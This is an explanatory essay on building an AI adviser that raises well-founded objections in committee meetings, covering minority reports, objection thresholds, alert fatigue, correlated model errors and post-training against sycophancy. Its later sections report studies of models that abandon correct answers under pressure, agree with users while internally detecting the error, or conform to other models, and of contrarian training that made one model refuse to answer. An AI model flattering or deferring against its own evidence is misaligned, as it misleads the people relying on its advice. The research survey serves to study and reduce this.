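When five AIs split three to two, participants were no more accurate after the advice than before it, and on two of the three tasks they became less confident. Some said they were confused. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not affect accuracy, though one participant said that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy".

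These results are a reason not to add a token dissenter to a panel just to reduce the majority's influence. They also give little reason to use a panel at all, since copies of one model can agree because they share an error. A committee that does use several models should see the minority's reasons as well as the count. Members who argue that "all three AIs agree" without explaining why the AIs agree are treating the panel as a vote.

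### Question, counterargument or minority report

Questions are the gentlest form of dissent. Lee and colleagues recommend asking short ones before a vote, such as which risk would grow under option A and how the group would manage it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites research in which people went along with systems that made confident statements instead of asking questions, because the systems sounded knowledgeable. A question leaves the thinking to the members, but they can easily ignore it. Nobody can later say whether a question was right, so a committee cannot learn from an adviser's questions how often to listen to the adviser.

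A counterargument gives members a position to refute. But a fluent model can write a convincing one for either side, so good prose is little evidence that the plan is wrong. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes an alternative proposed by the researcher Miller, in which the AI gives evidence for and against a person's own judgment and leaves the conclusion to them. This is less likely to push people into a bad decision, but they can overlook a decisive objection when it is one item in a balanced list.

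In a short minority report, the adviser puts that fact first and commits to a claim the committee can check. Suppose a housing association is about to accept the lowest of three bids for a new roof, $380,000 from a firm called Northgate. The next lowest bid is $412,000.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Northgate's roof will probably cost more than the $412,000 bid. |
| Evidence | The 2014 building survey records asbestos in the roof lining. Northgate's bid excludes asbestos removal, and the $412,000 bid includes it. |
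| Probability that the committee is wrong | 65%. "Wrong" means that Northgate's final bill exceeds $412,000. |
| What would change the adviser's mind | A fixed price for removal below $32,000, or proof that someone replaced the lining after 2014. |
| Cheapest check | Email Northgate today and ask for a price for removal. |

The probability is useful only because the report defines what being wrong means. Otherwise the adviser and the committee could both claim afterwards to have been right. Members have no reason to trust the probability until the adviser has a track record, and how high the probability must be before the adviser speaks is a separate decision. The fourth part gives members a way to win the argument, which may restore some of what Nemeth found missing in devil's advocates. The last part often matters most, because one email can settle a question the committee might otherwise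 debate for half an hour.

The report should fit on one screen. An adviser without enough evidence to fill in all five parts should ask a question instead. If members discuss the adviser's tone or eloquence more than its evidence, the adviser has gone back to making counterarguments.

### Who hears the objection

Participants seem to prefer an adviser that addresses the whole committee. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups did equally well with a shared facilitator and with private assistants, but participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions. The largest difference was in whether it felt like a collaborator. One person with a private assistant disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

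By contrast, *Can You Say This for Me?* cites an earlier finding that private prompts from an agent are more effective and better received than public ones. The two results may concern different kinds of message. A public reminder that someone has not spoken can embarrass them, while an objection to the plan concerns everyone.

Sending objections only to the chair would let an experienced person choose the moment and filter out the weak ones. It would also let the chair suppress objections to their own plan. Sending an objection to one member, such as the radiologist when it concerns a scan, lets someone with the right knowledge check it first. If it convinces her, she can raise it as her own view, and the committee hears dissent from someone who believes it. But she then faces the social consequences of dissenting, which the adviser was supposed to spare her, and she can also choose to keep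 quiet.

Objections to the plan should therefore go to everyone, and reminders to speak should go to individuals. A committee that routes objections through its chair should have someone other than the chair compare the adviser's log with the minutes. If the committee didn't hear some of the logged objections, the chair should have a good explanation.

### A protocol for the meeting

These choices fit together into a sequence that nobody has yet tested as a whole.

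1. Before the meeting, the adviser reads the case file and saves its conclusion. It doesn't see any member's opinion.
2. Each member privately writes down a choice, how sure they are, and the fact that matters most to them.
3. Members share those facts and discuss the case without the adviser. The chair reveals the votes only after everyone has spoken, so that an early favorite does not narrow the discussion.
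4. The chair states a provisional decision, and the software compares it with the adviser's saved conclusion.
5. If the two conflict and the adviser is sure enough, it posts one minority report to everyone. Otherwise, the screen shows that it raised no objection and reminds members that this is not approval.
6. A member other than the chair replies on the committee's behalf by accepting the objection, rejecting it with a reason or ordering the check. The adviser may respond once, to withdraw the objection or correct a fact.
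7. Members vote again in private, and the committee decides by its usual rule.
8. The secretary saves both rounds of votes, the report and the reply, and adds the outcome when the committee learns it.

The required reply follows a suggestion by Lee and colleagues. The private votes take only a minute on a phone, but a full reply takes longer. A committee that hears forty cases in an afternoon has time for the protocol only if the adviser rarely objects.

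The protocol can also become a ritual. The adviser objects in nearly every case, the reports start to resemble each other, and nobody would notice if the secretary reused last month's reply to answer this month's objection. When this happens, the adviser should object less often or go back to pointing out missing facts.

The signs are different when members ignore the adviser. Their replies shrink to a few words, nobody orders a check, and the second vote always matches the first. Ignoring the adviser is not a failure if its objections were wrong, so the secretary has to look at the cases where it later proved right. Lee and Lee also warn that dominant members may rebut an AI's message to strengthen their own position, without engaging with the disagreement behind it.

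The hardest problem to notice is that human members have stopped objecting, because the meetings seem to run well. The adviser raises the difficult points, someone answers them, and members who have doubts no longer feel any need to speak. *Can You Say This for Me?* also cites research in which a socially prominent agent suppressed people's critical thinking and made them feel less needed. The chair can check for this by counting the objections that members raise themselves and by holding every fifth meeting without the adviser. If members object less in those meetings than they did before the adviser arrived, they probably rely on it to dissent for them.

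## Setting the threshold for raising an objection

The meeting protocol lets the adviser object only when it is sure enough that the committee is wrong. How sure it needs to be depends on what an objection could lead to. The committee may drop a bad plan, drop a good one, or keep its plan and lose a few minutes. A builder who assigns rough values to these outcomes can calculate how likely the committee must be to be wrong before an objection is worth making.

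### Deriving the threshold

The calculation uses six quantities:

- p is the probability that the committee is wrong and the adviser's alternative is better.
- a is the chance that the committee heeds a right objection.
- h is the chance that it heeds a wrong one.
- B is the benefit of correcting an error.
- H is the harm of spoiling a good decision.
- C is the cost of discussing the objection, whether or not anyone heeds it.

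An objection is right with probability p, and the committee then heeds it with probability a, so the expected benefit is paB. It is wrong with probability 1 − p, which gives an expected harm of (1 − p)hH. The discussion costs C either way. The objection is therefore worth making when

paB − (1 − p)hH − C > 0

which rearranges to

p > (hH + C) / (aB + hH)

Suppose the committee accepts 60% of correct objections and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose also that correcting an error gains as much as spoiling a good decision loses (B = H = 1), and that discussing an objection loses one-fiftieth as much (C = 0.02). The threshold is then 0.12 / 0.70, or about 0.17. The adviser should object even when it thinks there is an 80% chance the committee is right, because this committee rejects 90% of wrong objections and so loses little by hearing them.

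Earlier research on advice to individuals supports the same approach. In the experiments reported in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), advising on every case was best when people judged the advice perfectly and disagreement placed no burden on them. In that case, h and C in the formula are both zero, so the threshold is zero too. Real people judge advice less well, so the system in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) estimates how likely a person is to accept a contradiction before determining whether to offer one. In a large experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people made better decisions and responded more positively to the advice when the system gave it only where it was predicted to help than when it gave advice every time.

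### How easily the committee is misled

Most committees probably heed more than 10% of wrong objections. The table applies the formula to measured rates, keeping B = H = 1 and C = 0.02.

| Who received the advice | Heeded when right (a) | Heeded when wrong (h) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented committee | 60% | 10% | 17% |
| Chanda's physicians | 64% | 35% | 37% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, reoffending task | 36% | 27% | 46% |
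| Tsuchiya and Baba, income task | 59% | 51% | 48% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, dating task | 42% | 44% | 53% |

The last three rows come from participants with a single AI adviser. All the measured rates describe people working alone who received recommendations, so a committee hearing objections may behave differently.

When discussion takes little time and B equals H, the threshold is close to h / (a + h), which depends only on the ratio of the rates h and a. Making the adviser more persuasive therefore doesn't justify more objections if members also accept proportionally more of the wrong ones. Giving members evidence they can check is more useful, because it should help them tell right objections from wrong ones.

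A committee can only roughly estimate a and h from the check on past cases described earlier. The results in that example give a threshold of 37%, but given the uncertainty about h alone, the right figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. It seems sensible to start near 50% and lower the threshold once the committee has shown it can reject bad objections. The objection to Northgate's roofing bid, at 65%, would pass even at the starting threshold.

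### A thousand decisions

Suppose a committee makes 1,000 decisions, of which 80 are wrong. The adviser objects to half of the errors and to 5% of the 920 sound decisions, making 40 right objections and 46 wrong ones. Its objection precision, the share of its objections that are right, is 47%. Its objection recall, the share of the committee's errors to which it objects, is 50%. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows vary it.

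| | Right and wrong objections | Precision | Errors fixed | Good decisions lost | Net gain | Net gain after discussion costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to 5% of sound decisions | 40 and 46 | 47% | 24 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 17.7 |
| Objects to 20% of sound decisions | 40 and 184 | 18% | 24 | 18.4 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| The same, but members heed only 40% of right objections | 40 and 184 | 18% | 16 | 18.4 | −2.4 | −6.9 |
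| Objects to 5% of sound decisions, but to only 10% of errors | 8 and 46 | 15% | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

The threshold is also the precision at which an adviser does as much good as harm. In the second row, the adviser's precision of 18% is just above the threshold of 17%, so it does slightly more good than harm. In the third row, the threshold rises to 24% because members heed fewer correct objections, and the same adviser does net harm.

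An adviser can have an acceptable average and still make many objections it should never have made. The adviser in the second row makes 138 more objections than the one in the first, and all 138 are wrong. Each objection therefore has to pass the threshold on its own.

Wrong objections accumulate quickly because most decisions are sound. Objecting to another 1% of the sound decisions adds about nine wrong objections, while catching another 1% of the errors adds less than one right objection. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, found a similar imbalance when they simulated a system that predicts where a radiologist will disagree with an AI. They used records from a chest X-ray tool in a Vietnamese hospital, where the two disagreed on 6.5% of findings on average. Compared with the existing tool, the system reduced the radiologist's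 workload by about 10% if it falsely predicted disagreement 1% of the time, but increased it by 12% if it did so 10% of the time. Raising the share of real disagreements it caught from 30% to 95% added only about 4 percentage points to the workload. The simulation used the researchers' guesses about how long each step takes, and it measured workload rather than accuracy.

### Alert fatigue

The third row assumes that members pay less attention when the adviser objects too often. Hospitals have long seen this with software that warns doctors about drugs and overdue tests. This effect, called alert fatigue, occurs when people receive so many warnings that they stop considering them properly.

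*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy warnings from one year at an Alabama hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Most of the overrides were probably reasonable, since in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug. But the severity of the reaction made almost no difference, as prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions.

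People seem less likely to accept warnings when they receive more of them, although the evidence is observational. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, which suggests that overload was a bigger problem than familiarity. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no link between the number of alerts and how often clinicians overrode them.

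Newer reviews mostly support the link. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects, and some staff had switched alarms off.

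Doctors do act on some warnings. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes made a painkiller riskier. Doctors changed or dropped the prescription 62.6% of the time. The rate was 96.1% for patients who had never been prescribed such a drug, but 25.1% for those who had been prescribed one within about the past 13 months. The warning's default option removed the drug, which probably raised these rates, but the gap between the two groups suggests that an adviser should save its objections for things the committee has not already considered.

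Fatigue would probably also make members heed fewer wrong objections, an effect the third row doesn't include. If both rates fell by a third, the committee would fix 16 errors and lose 12.3 good decisions. The burden of the discussions would be equivalent to losing another 4.5, so the adviser would still do slightly more harm than good.

A builder can include this effect in C, and it can be much larger than the loss from time spent on discussion. In the example, which uses invented numbers, 138 extra objections reduced the number of errors fixed from 24 to 16. That is a loss of about 0.06 corrected errors per objection, nearly three times the loss from discussion time. Adding it to C raises the threshold from 17% to about 25%.

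### When the adviser misses what the committee misses

A higher threshold can remove wrong objections, but it can't help the adviser catch more of the committee's errors. In the last row of the thousand-decision table, the adviser misses 90% of those errors, and the gain disappears. This could happen even with a quite accurate adviser if it made the same mistakes as the committee.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two judges are wrong together. If the committee's error rate is e, the adviser's is f and the correlation between their errors is r, then

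share of cases where both are wrong = ef + r√(e(1 − e)f(1 − f))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The table applies the formula to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, with a committee that gets 8% wrong and an adviser that gets 10% wrong.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Committee errors the adviser could catch |
|---|---|---|
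| 0 | 8 | 72 of 80 |
| 0.41 | 41 | 39 of 80 |
| 0.60 | 57 | 23 of 80 |
| 0.79 | 72 | 8 of 80 |

The two middle values come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), in which people and AI models answered the same questions. The errors of three-person panels correlated with a model's errors at 0.41, while two models' errors correlated with each other at 0.60. Both people and models were right less than two-thirds of the time, so the correlations could differ on easier decisions.

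Other comparisons suggest that AI can catch many human errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on more than 2,000 written cases. When a physician missed the diagnosis, the models listed it among their top five 31% to 51% of the time. In the orthopedic study described earlier, most physicians at both levels of seniority missed 17 of 40 rare diseases, and the model diagnosed 13 of those. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a majority of 48 experts misjudged 52 of 89 management research pitches, and a pair of specially trained models judged 32 of those correctly. But the cases in these studies were hard, so there were many human errors to catch, and two of the three studies compared AI with individual doctors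 rather than a committee.

An AI adviser is more likely to miss errors in the committee's plan if the plan also came from an AI, because models tend to make the same mistakes. This can happen when a member has asked a chatbot about the case the night before. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1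 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Buying the adviser from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using simple readouts of the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of readout it rose slightly.

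Adding models has limits too. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as two independent judges would. A vote among the 15 models tested on Colombian law was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including the strongest then available, all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of math problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

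#### Measuring the overlap

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before adopting an AI, hospitals compare its errors with clinicians' errors on the same past cases. A tumor board could do this with its own records. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the AI in 60, and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, so the overlap of 15 is 2.1 times what chance would produce. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if this ratio is above a cutoff such as 1.2.

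That rule looks too strict for a dissenter. This AI could raise 80 right objections and 60 wrong ones, a precision of 57% and a recall of 84%. At the invented committee's rates, it would be worth about 39 decisions per thousand after allowing for the discussion its objections require, more than twice as much as the adviser in the first row of the earlier table. The ratio is high mainly because errors are rare. It is also hard to measure, because Amoei and colleagues calculate that an AI with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. A committee would do better to count the errors the AI could catch and the sound decisions it would dispute. Both counts have to come from an AI that has not seen the committee's answers, because Everett's experiment showed how readily a model repeats them.

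### Decisions that cannot be undone

B and H have been equal so far, but they often differ, and the difference matters most when one of the options can't be undone. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely mistakes, but only the first is easy to reverse. The probability of an error is therefore not enough to decide whether to intervene.

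Suppose a housing association is about to demolish a building that might be worth repairing. Heeding a wrong objection would lose the association a few weeks, while heeding a correct one would save the building. With B = 5 and H = 1, the threshold falls from 17% to about 4%. Now suppose the association is about to accept the only offer for a piece of land, and the buyer will leave if it hesitates. Heeding a wrong objection would then lose the sale permanently. With B = 1 and H = 5, the threshold rises to 47%. The adviser therefore needs to know whether the committee's plan can be reversed and what would happen if the committee waited. Venture investors face even more lopsided payoffs, because missing one great company can cost them more than several failed investments.

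A threshold of 4% is only practical for a few decisions. If 8% of a committee's decisions are wrong, an adviser using that threshold could justify objecting to all of them without knowing anything about the individual cases. The committee should list in advance which kinds of decision count as irreversible, so that the adviser can't treat every case as irreversible.

Averages can also hide a small chance of disaster. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a separate limit on the probability of severe loss when an AI decides whether to act unprompted. A committee could likewise forbid its adviser to recommend any alternative with more than, say, a 1% chance of killing a patient, whatever the average benefit. The adviser could still question the committee's plan and suggest a further test.

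### A quota or a threshold

A committee may prefer a simpler rule, such as one objection per meeting. This is easy to explain and limits interruptions, but it does not adjust for how many mistakes the committee is making.

For example, an adviser might attend two meetings, again with a = 0.6, h = 0.1, B = H = 1 and C = 0.02. In the first, it gives three plans a 70%, 50% and 30% chance of being wrong. In the second, it gives the plan it doubts most an 8% chance. With a threshold of 17%, it objects to all three plans in the first meeting and stays silent in the second, for an expected gain of 0.69 decisions. If it must object exactly once per meeting, it gains 0.37 in the first and loses 0.06 in the second, for a total of 0.31. If it may object at most once per meeting, it stays silent in the second and the total is 0.37.

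A limit on the number of objections is still useful when the adviser's probabilities are unreliable. Suppose a meeting has ten plans that each have an 8% chance of being wrong, but an overconfident adviser puts each at 30%. With only a threshold, it would object to all ten and lose about 0.64 decisions, while a limit of one objection would reduce the loss to 0.06. A limit also works when the adviser can rank the cases correctly but cannot estimate their probabilities accurately. The limit is another reason for the adviser to read every file in advance, since otherwise it may use its one objection on the first weak case.

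In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), an AI agent may interrupt its user with only a fixed number of questions, and each question carries a penalty that is larger if the answer is unlikely to be useful. A committee could likewise combine a probability threshold with a maximum of two objections per meeting. If the adviser often reaches the maximum, either the committee is making many mistakes or the threshold is too low, and someone should check which.

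An adviser should examine cases near the threshold more closely before it speaks. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that reasons at length only when it is close to the threshold between speaking and staying silent. The agent raised fewer false alarms than simpler versions and still offered help in as many of the cases that needed it. A committee's adviser could use the extra time to search the file for a fact that would settle its doubt. Builders can also use B, H and C as rewards in training, so that the model learns when an objection is worth making.

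## Training a model to object when it has grounds

A threshold is useful only if the adviser estimates probabilities accurately and maintains an objection until someone offers a reason to drop it. Most language models need extra training, or at least careful instructions, to do either.

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of replies to the same message, one labelled as better. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The stages after pretraining are called post-training.

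### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people rate replies that agree with them as better, and training on those ratings teaches the model to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this in three large collections of human judgments. In the one with the largest overall gap, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the extra agreement was with users who were right. But in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on replies, the gap was 23.4 points on moral and personal claims that called for correction.

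*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three openly documented models through every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference optimization, which raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues attribute the sycophancy more to developers' choice of training examples than to users' tastes.

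In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B, and found the opposite. Under pressure from a user, the model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimization. In the most similar test by Yang and colleagues, preference optimization raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

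The results probably differ partly because the teams used different tests. Blank and colleagues used challenges such as "Are you sure?", which contain no argument. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to made-up justifications and citations, and these overturned most correct answers even before preference optimization. Both teams found that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less likely to abandon correct answers after preference optimization, so this stage is not harmful in itself.

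Blank and colleagues traced the increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy mainly to how its developers had made the preference pairs. In about half of them, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a tiny model, which was 22.5 times less sycophantic, wrote the rejected one. Preference optimization teaches a model whatever distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones, which here included sycophancy. Training on these pairs alone led to a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels is not a remedy, because it would also teach the model to write like the tiny one.

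Almost none of the training pairs showed a user disputing a fact, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious ones did not help. A builder therefore can't make training data safe by reading through it for flattery. It is more useful to measure the sycophancy of the models that wrote the replies.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reconciles some of the earlier findings by separating two behaviors. The first is being swayed by a claim that comes with the question. Base models already do this, and they give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The second is abandoning an answer after giving it, which mostly comes from post-training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of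 the correct answers they held least firmly. When the user named another answer, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. Three of the released models gave up even their firmest answers almost every time.

Hiding the members' votes from the adviser prevents the first behavior but not the second. In the meeting protocol described earlier, the second is most likely just after the adviser posts its minority report, when a member replies that the plan is fine.

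Builders should also be careful about what else they show the adviser, and can leave out the chair's biography because the adviser doesn't need it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Inside the model

A model that agrees with a mistake may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, investigated this by examining attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, in 12 models. In each model, a small set of heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, and much the same set was active whether the model was judging an isolated claim or agreeing with a mistaken user. When Pandey switched these heads off in a small model,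 Gemma-2-2B, its sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging facts barely changed (69% and 70%).

A model may already have the information it needs to object, which is encouraging for anyone building a dissenter. But training may not change the underlying mechanism. Pandey trained two models on 1,000 preference pairs designed to reduce sycophancy. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one model and from 52% to 28% in the other, but the shared signal hardly changed in either. Pandey suspects that a prompt that reactivates the path to agreement could bring sycophancy back.

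*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found another set of heads that carries the user's stated opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion starts to affect processing around layer 12, before the model begins retrieving its answer at layer 17. Switching off a few of these early heads removed most of the sycophancy and had little effect on accuracy. But asking "Are you sure?" worked through different heads, which suppressed the original answer. Training examples should therefore include both stated opinions and challenges like "Are you sure?", because a model that has learned to resist one may still give way to the other.

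### Giving way to other models

An adviser may also read the output of other AI systems, for example when a committee runs several advisers. Soffer and colleagues found that group labels change how strongly models conform. The 12 models they tested adopted a wrong majority answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label. The rate rose to 17.4% when the labels identified the majority as fellow AI assistants, and fell to 4.2% when the labels put the majority in an arbitrary "Group Green" and the model in "Group Blue".

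A correct dissenter could increase conformity, which rose to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter did not. Telling the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. If an adviser has to read other systems' conclusions, the builder should remove the labels and ask the adviser for its reasoning first.

### Rewarding agreement as well as disagreement

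The simplest way to make a model less agreeable is to show it many mistaken speakers and reward it for contradicting them, but this teaches it to disagree regardless of the evidence. If every speaker in the training data is wrong, a model that always disagrees gets a perfect score.

Balanced pairs prevent this. In the roofing decision from earlier, a builder can keep the member's words the same and change the file:

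| Member's statement | What the bid contains | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Northgate's price covers the asbestos." | A clause excluding asbestos removal | Disagrees and cites the clause | Agrees |
| "Northgate's price covers the asbestos." | A clause including asbestos removal | Agrees and cites the clause | Disagrees |

A model that always disagrees or always agrees now gets half of the pairs wrong. Only a model that reads the bid can get them all right. Tone and seniority also need balancing, because if the speakers who are wrong in the data are always rude, the model can learn to contradict rude people.

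Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated such pairs automatically. Two small models first answered a trivia question separately, then tried to persuade each other for up to four turns. At each turn, the software produced several alternative replies and continued the conversation from each one. A reply scored one point if it contained the right answer, plus one point for each right answer in the replies that followed from it. For example, a right reply that led to two more right answers scored 3, and a wrong alternative that led to one right answer scored 1. The first became the preferred reply and the second the rejected one.

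Most of the resulting pairs rewarded resistance, so the researchers discarded some of those to balance the set. They then trained models on the remaining pairs and tested them on new dialogues. In half of the dialogues, the model had a right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model had a wrong answer and its partner argued for the right one. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

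| Training pairs | Kept its right answer | Accepted a right correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist made this model worse even at resisting, partly because in some runs it began refusing to answer questions. The same training had the expected contrarian effect more clearly on the smaller Mistral-7B, which kept its right answers 65% of the time instead of 25% but accepted only 22% of right corrections instead of 66%. Balanced training also lowered Mistral's acceptance of right corrections, by about 6 points.

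A buyer could easily miss that the resist-only model is a contrarian, because it does best on a test in which an adversary argues only for false claims. In that test, the untrained Llama-3.1-70B adopted the false claims 61% of the time, the balanced version 23% and the resist-only version 15%.

The researchers found that a balanced model decided whether to switch by comparing how plausible it considered the two answers. The apparent confidence of either speaker made no significant difference. A committee would want this when a confident chair pushes back. But a model that strongly believes something false will still keep that belief. The experiments also covered only trivia and commonsense questions with known answers.

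### Practicing under pressure

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cheaper method called Pressure-Tune. It starts with multiple-choice science questions and assumes the model has answered correctly. A simulated user then objects and proposes a wrong answer chosen at random. A stronger model, given the right answer, writes a step-by-step rebuttal that explains the user's mistake and repeats the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the smaller model to imitate these rebuttals. The full training set had 11,190 dialogues.

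The table compares it with PinSFT, one of two versions of an earlier method called pinpoint tuning. Resistance is the share of cases in which the model did not adopt the user's wrong suggestion. Each cell gives resistance first, then accuracy on the same questions without pressure.

| Model | Before training | Pressure-Tune | PinSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30%, 81% | 85%, 82% | 42%, 49% |
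| Qwen2.5-7B | 2%, 90% | 55%, 90% | 81%, 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1%, 79% | 60%, 81% | 63%, 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6%, 80% | 83%, 77% | 52%, 40% |

PinSFT made some models resistant but greatly reduced their accuracy. The other version of pinpoint tuning preserved accuracy but left resistance below 20% in three of the four models. Pressure-Tune did better overall, and its largest loss of accuracy was in Llama-3.1-8B.

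However, the user in Pressure-Tune's training dialogues is always wrong, the same one-sided design that produced a contrarian in the previous experiment. Zhang and colleagues say the method preserves responsiveness to valid feedback, but the suggestions in their resistance tests are also always wrong, so a high resistance score doesn't show whether the model would accept a good correction. A committee's version should add dialogues where the member is right, such as one where Northgate has agreed a fixed price for asbestos removal and the preferred reply withdraws the objection.

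### Paying for honest probabilities

These methods teach a model which side to take but not how sure to be. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this worse. If a model gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns the same score as a well-founded answer, and claiming to be certain never lowers the score.

A squared-error penalty, also known as the Brier score, makes unjustified certainty costly. Suppose the true probability that the committee is wrong is p, and the adviser reports q. If the committee is wrong, the penalty is (1 − q)². If it is right, the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

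p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the adviser reports. The first term can't be negative and is zero only when q = p, so the adviser does best by reporting the true probability. If p is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.57, and reporting 0 to avoid trouble raises it to 0.30.

The penalty is also lower for an adviser that can tell good plans from bad ones. The committee in the earlier example gets 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong. An adviser that reports an 8% chance of error every time is calibrated, and its average penalty is about 0.074. Another adviser flags 86 plans, 40 of which are wrong. It reports 47% for each flagged plan and 4% for the rest, and its average penalty is about 0.060.

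The penalty isn't enough when the adviser also chooses an answer, such as an alternative plan, because the adviser could propose something absurd, report a zero probability of being right, and avoid the penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding 1 point for a right answer. If the adviser honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

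Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence reports has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A certainly wrong answer reported at 0% confidence scores 0, so the model would do better to give the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model sometimes had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

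| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt asking for confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers, with squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

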